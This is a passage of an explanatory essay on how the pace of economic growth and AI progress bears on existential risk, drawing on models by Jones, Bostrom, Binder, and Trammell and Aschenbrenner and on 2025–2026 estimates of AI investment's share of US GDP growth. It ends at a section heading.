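In his simplest version, each generation chooses how fast the economy grows during its lifetime. If consumption rises by a fraction g, the chance of surviving to enjoy it is e^(−dg), where d is the danger per unit of growth. The best choice depends on γ, which again measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With γ = 0.5 and d = 0.1, each generation chooses to become five times as rich as the last and accepts a 33 percent chance of death. If everyone would die at once, as in a nuclear holocaust, repeating this choice every generation makes extinction certain eventually. With γ at 1 or above, the wealth effect makes people put safety first as they get richer, and growth slows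 to zero, which ends the danger if they have survived until then.

The numbers are only illustrations. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that the total risk in Jones's models depends on where technology stops, not on how fast it gets there.

### How danger responds to pace

That conclusion depends on an assumption that Trammell and Aschenbrenner make explicit, which is that an experiment is equally dangerous however many others are going on at the same time. To relax it, they let the hazard rate depend on the speed of technological progress, dA/dt, as well as on the level of technology, A. Without precautions, their formula is

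hazard = constant × A^α × (dA/dt)^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) measures how strongly danger responds to pace. Moving faster also means spending less time at each level of technology, so the cumulative risk is

H = ∫ constant × A^α × (dA/dt)^(ζ−1) dA

If ζ is 1, the exponent on speed is zero, so speed does not affect the result. The table shows what happens when a world makes the same advances twice as fast.

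| ζ | Hazard rate | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Halved |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | 0.7 times as high |
| 1 | Doubled | Unchanged |
| 2 | Four times as high | Doubled |

The first row is pure state risk, and the third is Russian roulette. In the last row, danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiment, so experimenting faster makes a catastrophe both more likely and earlier.

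Nobody has measured ζ, but it could plausibly be above 1 for some technologies, because people learn between experiments. Bostrom gives an example from the history of nuclear testing. Before the first test in 1945, physicists correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1954, others calculated that a new bomb would yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not react. Bostrom imagines that the 1945 calculation had instead left a 1 percent chance of destroying all life, and that settling the matter would have taken ten more years of study. Waiting would then have removed much of the danger of that advance, although the scientists might have gone ahead anyway for fear of a German bomb.

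In this model, a world that slows down still makes all the advances that stopping would avoid, and if ζ is below 1, it faces more danger from them than a faster world would.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also work out what happens if a planner pays for safety. When more experiments are going on at once, each precaution prevents more harm, so the planner takes more of them. A brief acceleration then lowers the cumulative risk as long as ζ is less than

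1 + β/(γ − 1)

where β measures how much restraint helps, as before. With the values from their simulation, β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the threshold rises from 1 to 5. This looks like a strong case for speed, but it holds only once society has started paying for safety, and their simulation puts that point about 25 years in the future. Until then, the threshold is still 1.

The result also assumes that one precaution can cover many experiments, as monitoring a city's sewage for new diseases protects against every laboratory there at once. Safety equipment that each laboratory has to buy for itself doesn't fit this assumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their model is not a thorough study of growth and step risk, and that in other plausible models policy would probably not favour speed in this way.

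### Ten advances

Suppose that humanity has ten dangerous advances to make, each with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. Until the tenth advance makes the world safe, humanity also faces a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year from things like nuclear war. The chance of surviving all ten advances is 0.99^10, or 90.4 percent. If they take 10 years, the chance of surviving the background hazard is 99.0 percent, so the overall chance of survival is 89.5 percent. If they take 100 years, the overall chance is 81.8 percent.

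The fast world is more likely to survive here because each advance carries the same danger however quickly it arrives, while the total danger from the background hazard grows with time. If the tenth advance did nothing about the background hazard, the fast world would face it for another 90 years. Its chance of surviving to year 100 would then be 81.8 percent, the same as the slow world's, and speed would have changed only the date of the danger.

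Now let the danger of each advance depend on pace.

| | Ten advances in 10 years | Ten advances in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each advance carries a 1% risk | 89.5% | 81.8% |
| Haste doubles the risk of each advance | 80.9% | 81.8% |
| Extra time halves the risk of each advance | 89.5% | 86.1% |

The slow path is slightly safer in the second row, while the fast path is still safer in the third, even though haste doubles the risk of each advance in both. The results differ because the slow path's extra 90 years add 0.09 to the cumulative risk, or about 0.9 percentage points for each advance. The slow path is safer only if haste adds more than that to the risk of each advance. It adds 1 point in the second row, where the risk rises from 1 to 2 percent, but only half a point in the third, where it rises from 0.5 to 1 percent. Knowing which path is safer therefore requires knowing not just that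 haste is dangerous, but how many points of risk it adds and how large the background hazard is.

The safest pace may also be an intermediate one. If the risk of each advance is proportional to the pace, at 1 percent for one advance a year and 0.1 percent for one a decade, then the chance of survival is almost the same over 10 years (89.5 percent) as over 100 (89.6 percent), but rises to 93.9 percent over about 32 years. This pattern underlies Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later claim that the risk-minimising growth rate is positive but can have an upper limit.

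*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* makes a similar comparison for superintelligence. It estimates that a one-year delay would reduce AI risk by about 1 percent and add only 0.0001 percent in natural risks such as asteroids. Even if the reduction is only 1 percent of a 10 percent risk, it is a thousand times the added natural risk. But with the background hazard in the example above, a year's delay would add 0.1 percentage points of risk, exactly as much as it removed. The paper argues that human-made state risks are not very high either, so it still favours delay. The case for delay depends at least as much on the 1 percent estimate, which assumes that people would use the extra year to make AI safer.

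### When safety does not speed up with technology

In the examples so far, acceleration moves every technology forward together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample, without this balance, in which speed is fatal. Let the hazard rate be

A × (1 + t)^(−2)

where t is time. Better technology raises the danger, while safety improves with the calendar and takes no notice of how fast technology is moving. In a slow world, A = (1 + t)^0.5. The hazard rate is then (1 + t)^(−1.5), which adds up to 2 over the whole future, so the chance of surviving forever is e^(−2), or 13.5 percent. In a fast world, A = (1 + t)^1.5 and the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(−0.5). It still falls toward zero, but so slowly that the total grows without limit, and the chance of survival is zero.

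The result reverses if safety depends on the level of technology instead of the date. If each level of technology in the fast world comes with the same protection it had in the slow one, the fast world's chance of survival rises to about 75 percent, while the slow world's is still 13.5 percent. The acceleration is the same as before, but protection now arrives early too.

Some protections depend mainly on growth, while others depend more on the passage of time. Vaccines and sensors come from research, so growth probably brings them forward. Trust between rival governments may take decades to build at any growth rate, and a legislature that needs five years to pass a law on AI may still need five years if AI advances twice as fast. Richer and better educated societies may also govern themselves better, so growth may speed up even these slow protections somewhat. But if part of safety depends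 on time alone, faster growth would speed up AI and the other protections without speeding up that part.

### Changing the order instead of the speed

Jones's fuller model has two kinds of research, one that raises consumption and one that saves lives, and society chooses how many scientists to put into each. He notes that engineers can try to make a car engine more powerful or less polluting. In this model, concern for safety might slow growth from 4 percent to 1 percent, but it never stops growth.

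Bostrom's principle of differential technological development applies the same idea to catastrophes. The principle is to slow dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce it. This makes sense even if humanity will eventually invent everything it can, because the order still matters. A protection should ideally come before the danger it protects against, and if it can't, a shorter gap is better.

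In the ten-advance example, suppose that one advance halves the risk of every later one. If it comes last, it reduces no risk, and the chance of survival on the fast path is still 89.5 percent. Moving it to first place raises that chance to 93.7 percent without changing the pace.

Bostrom would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for bombs being easier to build. He would speed up technology for monitoring disease outbreaks and detecting secret weapons programmes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, whose main result favours general acceleration, agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce the risk of pandemics more than any change in the overall speed of research. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* adds that if transformative AI could come soon,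 even several years of differential development could be quite valuable. It proposes directing effort toward goals other than speeding up science, without trying to slow science down.

A head start doesn't help with every danger. Bostrom points out that some protections may be much harder to invent than the weapons they are meant to stop, and that attackers may keep the advantage even with the best possible technology. If a protection takes fifty years longer to invent than the weapon, bringing it forward by ten years still leaves a gap of forty years.

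### Poor countries, whole economies and AI chips

Whether growth changes more than the date of the danger depends partly on what is growing. Poor countries grow largely by using technology that already exists elsewhere. Giving a town its first reliable electricity supply requires no new invention, so this kind of growth should add very little step risk until the country does a lot of research of its own. It probably adds some, because some dangers increase as more people can afford the necessary equipment.

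Growth in the rich economies that do most of the world's research is closer to the balanced acceleration in the models. It brings forward both dangerous and protective inventions, so it could raise or lower the total risk.

Growth in AI computing is much less balanced. In the scenario Gan uses, capability research gets ten times as much computing power as safety research, so new chips split the same way would do far more to advance AI than to make it safe. This resembles a milder form of the counterexample, because safety research does get a share.

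### Technologies that are hard to separate

Differential development requires people to know which inventions are dangerous and to be able to advance safe ones without advancing the dangerous ones too. Bostrom admits that it makes no sense in his original urn, where nobody can predict a ball's colour. He therefore adds textures that hint at the colour, and strings or elastic bands that join some balls, so that pulling one out drags others along. He also imagines a crowd reaching into the urn for money and fame, so someone else may draw a dark ball that a careful researcher leaves alone.

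Machines that make DNA help people design vaccines, but they also help people build viruses. Bostrom advises thinking twice before speeding up their development. He also suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA for everyone else, which would keep most of the benefit and make misuse harder.

The tighter the links are, the more they matter. Suppose a protection would arrive ten years after the danger it protects against, and extra funding brings the protection forward by six years. If the link also brings the danger forward by two years, the gap shrinks from ten years to six. If it brings the danger forward by six years, only the dates change and the gap is still ten years.

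AI chips are hard to regulate by use because the same chip can be used to train a stronger model, test an existing one for safety or answer customers' questions. Gan cites research suggesting that outsiders can detect and monitor large amounts of computing power, and can treat training separately from serving customers. Separating safety research from capability research is harder. Gan says that under a rule moving computing power from capability research to safety research, a regulator would have to check that dedicated capability research has stopped and that the computing power set aside for safety research is used for it.

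## How much AI risk the gains from growth would justify

Someone can believe that AI progress makes extinction more likely and still want it to continue. A successful AI could make everyone much richer and cure diseases that would otherwise kill them, and people accept some danger for the sake of gains whenever they drive to work. So it matters both whether growth raises the risk and how much risk the gains are worth. Serious attempts to estimate the second have produced answers from zero to 97 percent.

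### When to switch the AI off

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023; journal version 2024) models a planner who chooses how many years, T, to run an AI. While the AI runs, consumption grows at a rate g, and each year there is a chance δ that the AI kills everyone. After T years, consumption per person has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT). If people survive, they keep the higher consumption forever.

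Another year of AI adds a little to everyone's consumption and risks everyone's life, so the planner needs to value life in terms of consumption. Jones writes v(c) for the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For an average American he puts the first at about $250,000 and the second at about $40,000, which makes v about 6 today. The planner should keep the AI running as long as δ × v(c) is less than g, and stop when

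v(c) = g/δ

Jones assumes growth of 10 percent a year and tries a risk of 1 percent a year, a figure he calls "completely made up". The ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is then 10. A year of life is worth only 6 times annual consumption today (v = 6), so the planner starts the AI and runs it until people are rich enough for v to reach 10. If the AI is twice as dangerous, the ratio is 5 and the planner never starts it. The dividing line is a risk of about 1.7 percent a year, and nobody knows the actual risk well enough to say whether it is higher or lower.

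How long the planner runs the AI depends on γ, the speed at which extra consumption loses value. At a risk of 1 percent a year, Jones gets these results:

| γ | Years of AI | Consumption rises to | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. The value of life relative to consumption, v, then rises slowly, by only about 0.7 per doubling, so getting from 6 to 10 takes nearly six doublings. When γ is 2, v rises roughly in line with consumption, and a 57 percent increase in consumption is enough to raise v from 6 to 10.

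The planner accepts a one-in-three risk of human extinction for a small expected gain. On the model's scale, wellbeing rises from 6 to 10 if humanity survives, which happens two times in three, so expected wellbeing is about 6.7, an improvement of 12 percent. Stopping after 20 years would carry an 18 percent risk and secure nearly four fifths of that improvement. The second 20 years add another 15 percentage points of risk for just over a fifth of it.

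Under the same rule, the risk a person should accept depends on how much they consume. If γ is 2, an American with half the average consumption should accept an AI with a risk of up to 4 percent a year, while one with twice the average should refuse anything above about 0.8 percent. By this reasoning, the owners of AI companies should be among the most cautious people. In later slides, Jones (2025) wonders whether entrepreneurs are not very risk averse, which would put them closer to the first row of the table.

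### When AI also postpones ordinary death

In Jones's second model, the AI either kills everyone when the planner launches it or is safe from then on. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk of extinction that the planner would accept.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
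|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Even infinite consumption is worth little to a cautious planner. When γ is 2, wellbeing is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so unlimited wealth would add only one seventh of the maximum. Ordinary growth would deliver part of that gain anyway. Accounting for this growth halves the acceptable risk in Jones's formula, from one in seven to one in fourteen, which is the 7.1 percent in the table.

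Gains in life expectancy don't have diminishing returns the way gains in consumption do. Suppose AI halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Jones's planner discounts the future by 1 percent a year on top of the death rate, so a life at a constant level of wellbeing is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years, without the AI and 1/0.015, or about 67 years, with it. A 75 percent chance of 67 years is worth about the same as a certain 50, so the planner breaks even at a 25 percent risk, even if the AI adds nothing to consumption. Jones notes that dying from cancer and dying from AI are the same to the person who dies, so only the total risk matters.

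The acceptable risk therefore depends heavily on whether AI also brings medical advances that lengthen lives. In one of Growiec and Prettner's calibrations, the chance of doom after a takeover is 19 percent. That is about four times what the planner with γ = 2 would accept for fast growth alone, but well below what the same planner would accept for fast growth and longer lives.

If AI brings medical gains, a planner who cares more about the distant future would accept more risk, because every future generation would live longer too. In Jones's example, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent as the planner becomes more patient. Without the medical gains, it falls toward zero.

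This result depends heavily on what happens if the planner refuses AI. In the model, a world without AI never gets the longer lives. If ordinary medicine would halve the death rate a century later, refusing AI would only delay longer lives by a century, while extinction would prevent all future lives. A patient planner would then be cautious again. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best while safety work can still lower the risk, and that his calculations apply once it can't. He also points out that his planner sees no difference between a 10 percent chance of extinction and the certain death of 10 percent of the population, though many people think extinction is much worse.

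### How much to spend on safety

The same reasoning applies to how much to spend on AI safety. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. To limit deaths, the United States gave up economic activity worth about 4 percent of GDP. Many experts think the danger from AI over the next decade is at least as large. Jones uses the 4 percent figure to show what a country will give up when it takes such a risk seriously, without claiming that it was the right response to Covid.

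American government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, that is 5 to 6 percent of GDP a year. This is the most people should pay to remove the whole risk.

Jones then builds a model in which money removes only some of it. His main case has these assumptions:

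- There is a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone at the end of a ten-year period.
- Half of that risk would remain however much people spent.
- Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest.
- A life is worth about 180 years of average consumption, and future generations count for nothing.

Optimal spending in the model is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If the initial risk is half as large, the optimal share falls to 8.3 percent. If the planner also values one future generation the size of the present population, it rises to 29.5 percent. Jones is unsure of all these inputs, so he also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The average optimal share was 8.1 percent. It was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it, and at least 1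 percent of GDP in 65 percent of them.

These shares seem too high on Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person. That spending removes a third of a percentage point of risk, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to count the cost in ten-year periods and the value of life in single years, which overstates the value of safety relative to its cost by a factor of ten.

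With that corrected and everything else unchanged, the best amount to spend against a 1 percent risk is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4 percent. The best share of GDP to spend is about 8 percent at a 5 percent risk and 15.8 percent at a 10 percent risk. Jones recommends that same 15.8 percent for a 1 percent risk. The case for very large spending therefore depends on a larger risk than he assumed. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was higher, at 5 or 10 percent depending on the wording of the question.

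The detailed figures come from a March 2025 draft. The chapter Jones later published still concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases he considers. The newspaper DT Next put actual spending at 0.03 percent of what he estimated could be justified. Even if his estimate is ten times too high, actual spending would be only 0.3 percent of the justified amount.

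### Forty years or fourteen hundred

Longer lives did most of the work in Jones's riskiest cautious cases, and they are the centre of Bostrom's argument. He supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. A superintelligence might keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07 percent a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching it has a probability x of killing everybody at once, it still raises life expectancy as long as

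(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent, but that threshold depends on how many years superintelligence would add to the average life. If it added only 20, the break-even risk would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure compares launching immediately with never launching, and few people want either. Suppose instead that safety work lowers the risk by a steady proportion each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. Bostrom shows that the wait that maximises life expectancy is

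t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk today and r is the rate at which it falls (about 0.105 if it falls by 10 percent a year). The death rates before and after the launch are m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, it is best to launch at once. It implies the following waits, in years:

| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
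|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

Long waits make sense only when the initial risk is high and safety work is neither very fast nor very slow. If it is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, most people now alive would die before it made much difference.

The formula probably overstates the harm of short waits. It assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year, because a constant death rate of 1/40 gives an average of 40 more years of life. But Bostrom also says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, so the average of 40 years can be right even though 2.5 percent is much too high for the next few years. If the risk starts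 at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, using 0.75 percent instead lengthens the best wait from 8 months to about 11 years, or a little less if one allows for ageing.

### Discounting, quality of life and a late pause

Bostrom's answers also depend a good deal on what people value. Suppose the risk is 50 percent and falls by only 1 percent a year. In the table, the best choice is then to launch at once. If people discount future years at 3 percent, the centuries after a successful launch count for much less, and the best choice under the formula is to wait 29 years. But if life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, it is again best to launch at once, because impatient people want the better life soon.

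People may also value the thousandth year of life less than the fiftieth. Few would accept a coin toss between dying now and doubling the time they have left. Bostrom allows for this using estimates from health economics, but in these the value of extra years declines much more slowly than the value of extra consumption does in Jones's model. With the middle estimate, the simple break-even risk falls only from 97 to about 93 percent.

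A more drastic view is that a life is more or less complete at seventy. Bostrom concedes that the best launch date would then be significantly later, since the young would have much to lose and the old little to gain. He rejects the view because he thinks the illness and loneliness of old age put people off living longer, rather than the number of years. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

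His more elaborate models let the pace of safety work vary. Like Amodei, he expects it to speed up once researchers have a capable system to study. The system can also help them, but progress slows again once they have solved the easier problems. In these models, the best plan is often to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of the scenarios, this means speeding up AI research today.

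The plan works only if someone pauses before full deployment. Bostrom notes that the leading developer could use its lead to take extra precautions, but says that such leads are currently only a few months. He also says a pause could backfire. Research might move to less careful countries or into the military, a recession might make people see the world as a fight over limited resources, or a temporary ban might become permanent.

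### Whose deaths set the pace

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting standpoint. An impersonal standpoint would also count people who might be born later, whom he says he will deal with in future work.

A model published by Binder in 2021, which Bostrom cites, looks for the AI launch date that maximises humanity's chance of survival. Let h be the yearly extinction risk from everything except AI, and let S be the probability that a launch would go well. Waiting improves the odds of survival as long as S's yearly percentage growth is greater than h. The best time to launch is when that growth rate equals h.

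For example, suppose the background hazard h is 0.1 percent a year and safety work reduces the risk from AI by 10 percent a year. When the risk from AI is 20 percent, a year's work raises the chance of success from 80 to 82 percent, far more than the background hazard lowers it. When the risk is 1 percent, a year's work raises the chance of success only from 99 to 99.1 percent, and waiting no longer helps. Starting from a 20 percent risk, humanity should wait about 29 years.

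The table above gives 8 months for the same AI and the same safety work. Almost all of the difference comes from which deaths count as losses from waiting. In Bostrom's model, a person who dies before the launch loses everything, and 2.5 percent of people die each year. In Binder's, somebody else takes that person's place, so a loss occurs only if civilisation ends, which is 25 times less likely in a given year. The best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to about 19 percent in Bostrom's model and below 1 percent in Binder's.

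Binder's rule also suggests who might launch AI too early. A government that fears for its own survival, or an elderly billionaire, faces a higher hazard than humanity as a whole, and under the rule a higher hazard justifies accepting more risk.

### Would anyone take the gamble?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to almost everything about this approach. He counts Bostrom among the main influences on his own views about AI, and Bostrom's paper shocked him. He thinks that the restriction to existing people works as a "deniability clause". In his view, readers will conclude that the world should hurry, and if anyone complains, Bostrom can say that he was only working out what one standpoint implies.

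Häggström also expects that most people would reject a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. That is a guess, and a person with a terminal illness might answer differently. But it raises a problem for Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery, because a surgeon needs the patient's consent and Bostrom doesn't discuss consent in his paper. Häggström would require at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. A ban would also harm people who never agreed to it, including those who would die waiting for a cure, although a ban, unlike extinction, could be reversed.

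Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of doom could equally stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. His arithmetic then implies that killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years would be a slight improvement, since 3 percent of 1,400 is 42 years and the average person now has 40 left. Most people would call this mass murder, so they evidently care about something other than the average number of years people have left, and an account of what they would accept has to include it.

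Bostrom has replied to critics that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting standpoint on its own. He regards it as one part of a more plausible view, and thinks it is ordinary philosophical practice to work out the implications of each part separately. His earlier papers did the same for the impersonal standpoint. He also argues that real governments take an even narrower view, since they give little weight to foreigners, let alone to people who might live thousands of years from now. He warns in the paper that its results don't support any particular policy.

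This is a fair defence of the paper as philosophy, but it is less convincing as a guide to when to launch, because people alive today also care about what happens after them. Bostrom argues that old people who would wait for their grandchildren's sake are roughly balanced by young people who would hurry for their grandparents' sake. But this counts only concern for people who are alive now. It leaves out the wish that humanity should continue, which gives even a childless person a reason to wait.

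Even a weak concern for future generations can change how much AI risk people should accept. In Bostrom's basic model, if the risk that AI causes extinction starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, people who care only about their own life expectancy should wait 9.4 years and then accept a 19 percent risk. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come later, they could wait nearly 20 years, and the risk would fall to about 6 percent.

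## How closely economic growth and AI progress move together

Jones's planner accepts some danger because Jones assumes that AI would raise growth to 10 percent a year. The growth beta of AI risk, the tendency of that risk to be higher in futures with more growth, depends on a similar assumption that AI progress and economic growth come together. By late 2026 AI had advanced a long way, but the American economy was still growing at a fairly ordinary rate. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put the annual growth rate at 2.2 percent in the second quarter and 4.3 percent in the third. The third-quarter rate was the highest in three years, according to Milliyet's *ABD ekonomisi üçüncü çeyrekte yüzde 4,3 büyüdü* (2026), but Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) puts the average since 1947 at 3.1 percent.

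### Growth from AI investment, before and after imports

GDP counts only what a country produces itself. If an American company buys an imported server for $10,000, investment rises by $10,000, statisticians subtract $10,000 for the import, and GDP stays the same. Estimates that skip the subtraction credit the United States with other countries' production. The error can be large because computing equipment may account for three quarters of the cost of an AI data centre, and most of that money goes abroad, as Tom's Hardware reported.

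The economist Jason Furman produced the best-known high estimate of AI's contribution to growth, which does not subtract imports. He calculated that without investment in information-processing equipment and software, the American economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025, Fortune (2025) reported. Knightley (2026), in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, compares several measures for the year to the second quarter of 2026. His broad measure resembles Furman's, while his core measure excludes items such as photocopiers and medical instruments.

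US Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) also try to allow for imports. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, they add up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtract net imports of computers and parts. By this method, AI investment contributed 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1 percent growth in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Without subtracting imports, the contribution would be about 1.2 points.

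Estimates for 2025 as a whole are lower. The analyst Joseph Politano attributes only 0.2 percentage points of that year's 2.2 percent growth to AI investment. Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, put the effect at "basically zero", as TechRadar's *'Basically zero'* reported.

| Estimate | Period | Imports subtracted? | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | No | 92% |
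| Knightley, broad measure | Year to mid-2026 | No | 50% |
| Knightley, core measure | Year to mid-2026 | No | 44% |
| Knightley, core measure | Year to mid-2026 | Yes | 36% |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Yes | 35% |
| Politano | 2025 | Yes | 9% |
| Hatzius | 2025 | Yes | About zero |

The four estimates that subtract imports still range from zero to over a third. They cover different periods, and there is no agreed way to identify AI in the national accounts. Knightley counts all growth in software and computer investment as AI, including ordinary office computers, and suspects that this makes his figures somewhat too high. Official growth figures also change. Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* took its figure of 0.63 points from the same Federal Reserve work when official growth for that quarter was 1.6 percent, and that growth figure has since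 risen to 2.5 percent.

In the third quarter of 2026, US growth reached 4.3 percent, but AI investment added almost nothing to it once imports were subtracted. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) cites an estimate that AI-related imports took 1.5 points off growth, but its conclusion that AI investment is holding the economy back is wrong, because the same equipment also counts as investment. The quarter may have been unusual, since Kommersant reports that companies were buying early to avoid tariffs due in December.

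None of these calculations shows how fast the economy would have grown without AI. Some of the builders, electricity and credit would have gone to other projects. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* describes businesses that can't find construction workers, and computer prices rising at 13 percent a year after decades of decline. On the other hand, AI has pushed up share prices, and shareholders spend some of their gains. Knightley estimates this extra spending at about $144 billion a year, or 0.44 percent of GDP, but he attributes the whole rise in household financial wealth since late 2022 to AI.

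American GDP may also be the wrong measure for the risk from AI. An imported chip adds nothing to American GDP because imports are subtracted, but it adds to the GDP of the country that made it, and therefore to world GDP.

### Growth from using AI

The growth discussed so far comes from building data centres. It depends on how much companies expect to earn from AI, and it would happen even if the finished data centres turned out to be useless. In the models that predict 10 or 20 percent growth, the growth comes from AI doing people's work, which would raise output per hour.

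There is little sign of this yet in the economy as a whole. Soto and colleagues find that output per hour has grown faster in industries highly exposed to AI, such as finance and information, than in less exposed ones. But the trends have been fairly steady over time, so most of the difference probably has causes other than AI.

Experiments with individual workers, by contrast, consistently find that AI tools make them more productive. Soto and colleagues suggest several reasons why these gains don't show up in broader productivity data. Experiments usually measure single tasks, and a programmer who writes code faster may still have to wait for someone to approve it. Many firms that report using AI use it very little. Official statistics also measure the output of services badly, especially when prices fall.

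A rough calculation shows how easily such gains could go unnoticed in the statistics. In August 2025, 37 percent of American workers used generative AI, according to *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026). If it made each of them 10 percent more productive at a fifth of their work, output per worker would rise by 0.37 × 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.7 percent. Spread over three years, that is about a quarter of a percentage point a year, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

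Earlier general-purpose technologies took years to raise measured productivity, so the lack of a productivity boom from AI so far is weak evidence against a future one. But the evidence that AI progress already drives growth is mainly spending on construction and equipment.

### What pays for the computing power

The other half of the premise is that growth speeds up AI. Spending on AI has grown far faster than the economy. The research firm Capital Economics forecasts that the largest cloud computing companies will roughly double their capital spending to about $800 billion in 2026 and reach $1 trillion in 2027, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (2026). If this spending only kept pace with the economy, an extra percentage point of growth would have added about $4 billion to the 2025 total, roughly a hundredth of the increase forecast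 for 2026.

Companies were investing heavily in AI while much of the economy was weak, so the money does not come from general prosperity either. Knightley finds that other business investment fell year on year for six quarters in a row, up to early 2026, and that households' real incomes have hardly grown. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reported that housing investment had fallen in six of the last seven quarters.

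Investors' optimism explains the AI spending boom better than low interest rates do. Spending accelerated even though the yield on ten-year government bonds rose by about a percentage point over the year to October 2026. The technology-heavy Nasdaq share index has risen 130 percent since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and high share prices make it easier for companies to raise money. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics told CBS News that the major AI companies would need $2 trillion in revenue by the early 2030s to justify continued spending on this scale, and he thinks they are very unlikely to reach it. If investors come to agree with him, spending could fall even in a healthy economy.

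Government support could further weaken the link between economic growth and AI progress. The US government treats AI as a matter of national security and has been willing to support it. A government that fears a rival may continue that support during a recession.

Spending $800 billion a year on data centres still requires a rich economy. One a tenth the size of America's could not easily find the money, however optimistic its investors were. A deep recession might also cut the profits that pay for much of the building. Yudkowsky's claim that a richer world does more AI research is probably right over several decades, but over a few years the mood of investors matters much more than whether the economy grows at 2 or 3 percent.

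By one measure, AI capability has grown much faster than the economy. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software task that an AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. That is a 61-fold increase in 29 months, or a doubling about every five months. A later correction reduced recent values by up to 20 percent. At its long-run average rate, American output grows by less than 8 percent in 29 months.

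Growth was also much less steady than AI progress. A chart in Brown's (2026) *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter* shows that growth rose from 0.1 percent in the first quarter of 2025 to 4 percent in the second, then fell to 0.2 percent by the fourth. AI kept improving throughout. But a few quarters of data can't rule out a connection that takes longer to appear, and METR's tasks come mostly from software, where AI companies have concentrated their efforts.

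### Why a boom and a feared extinction both raise interest rates

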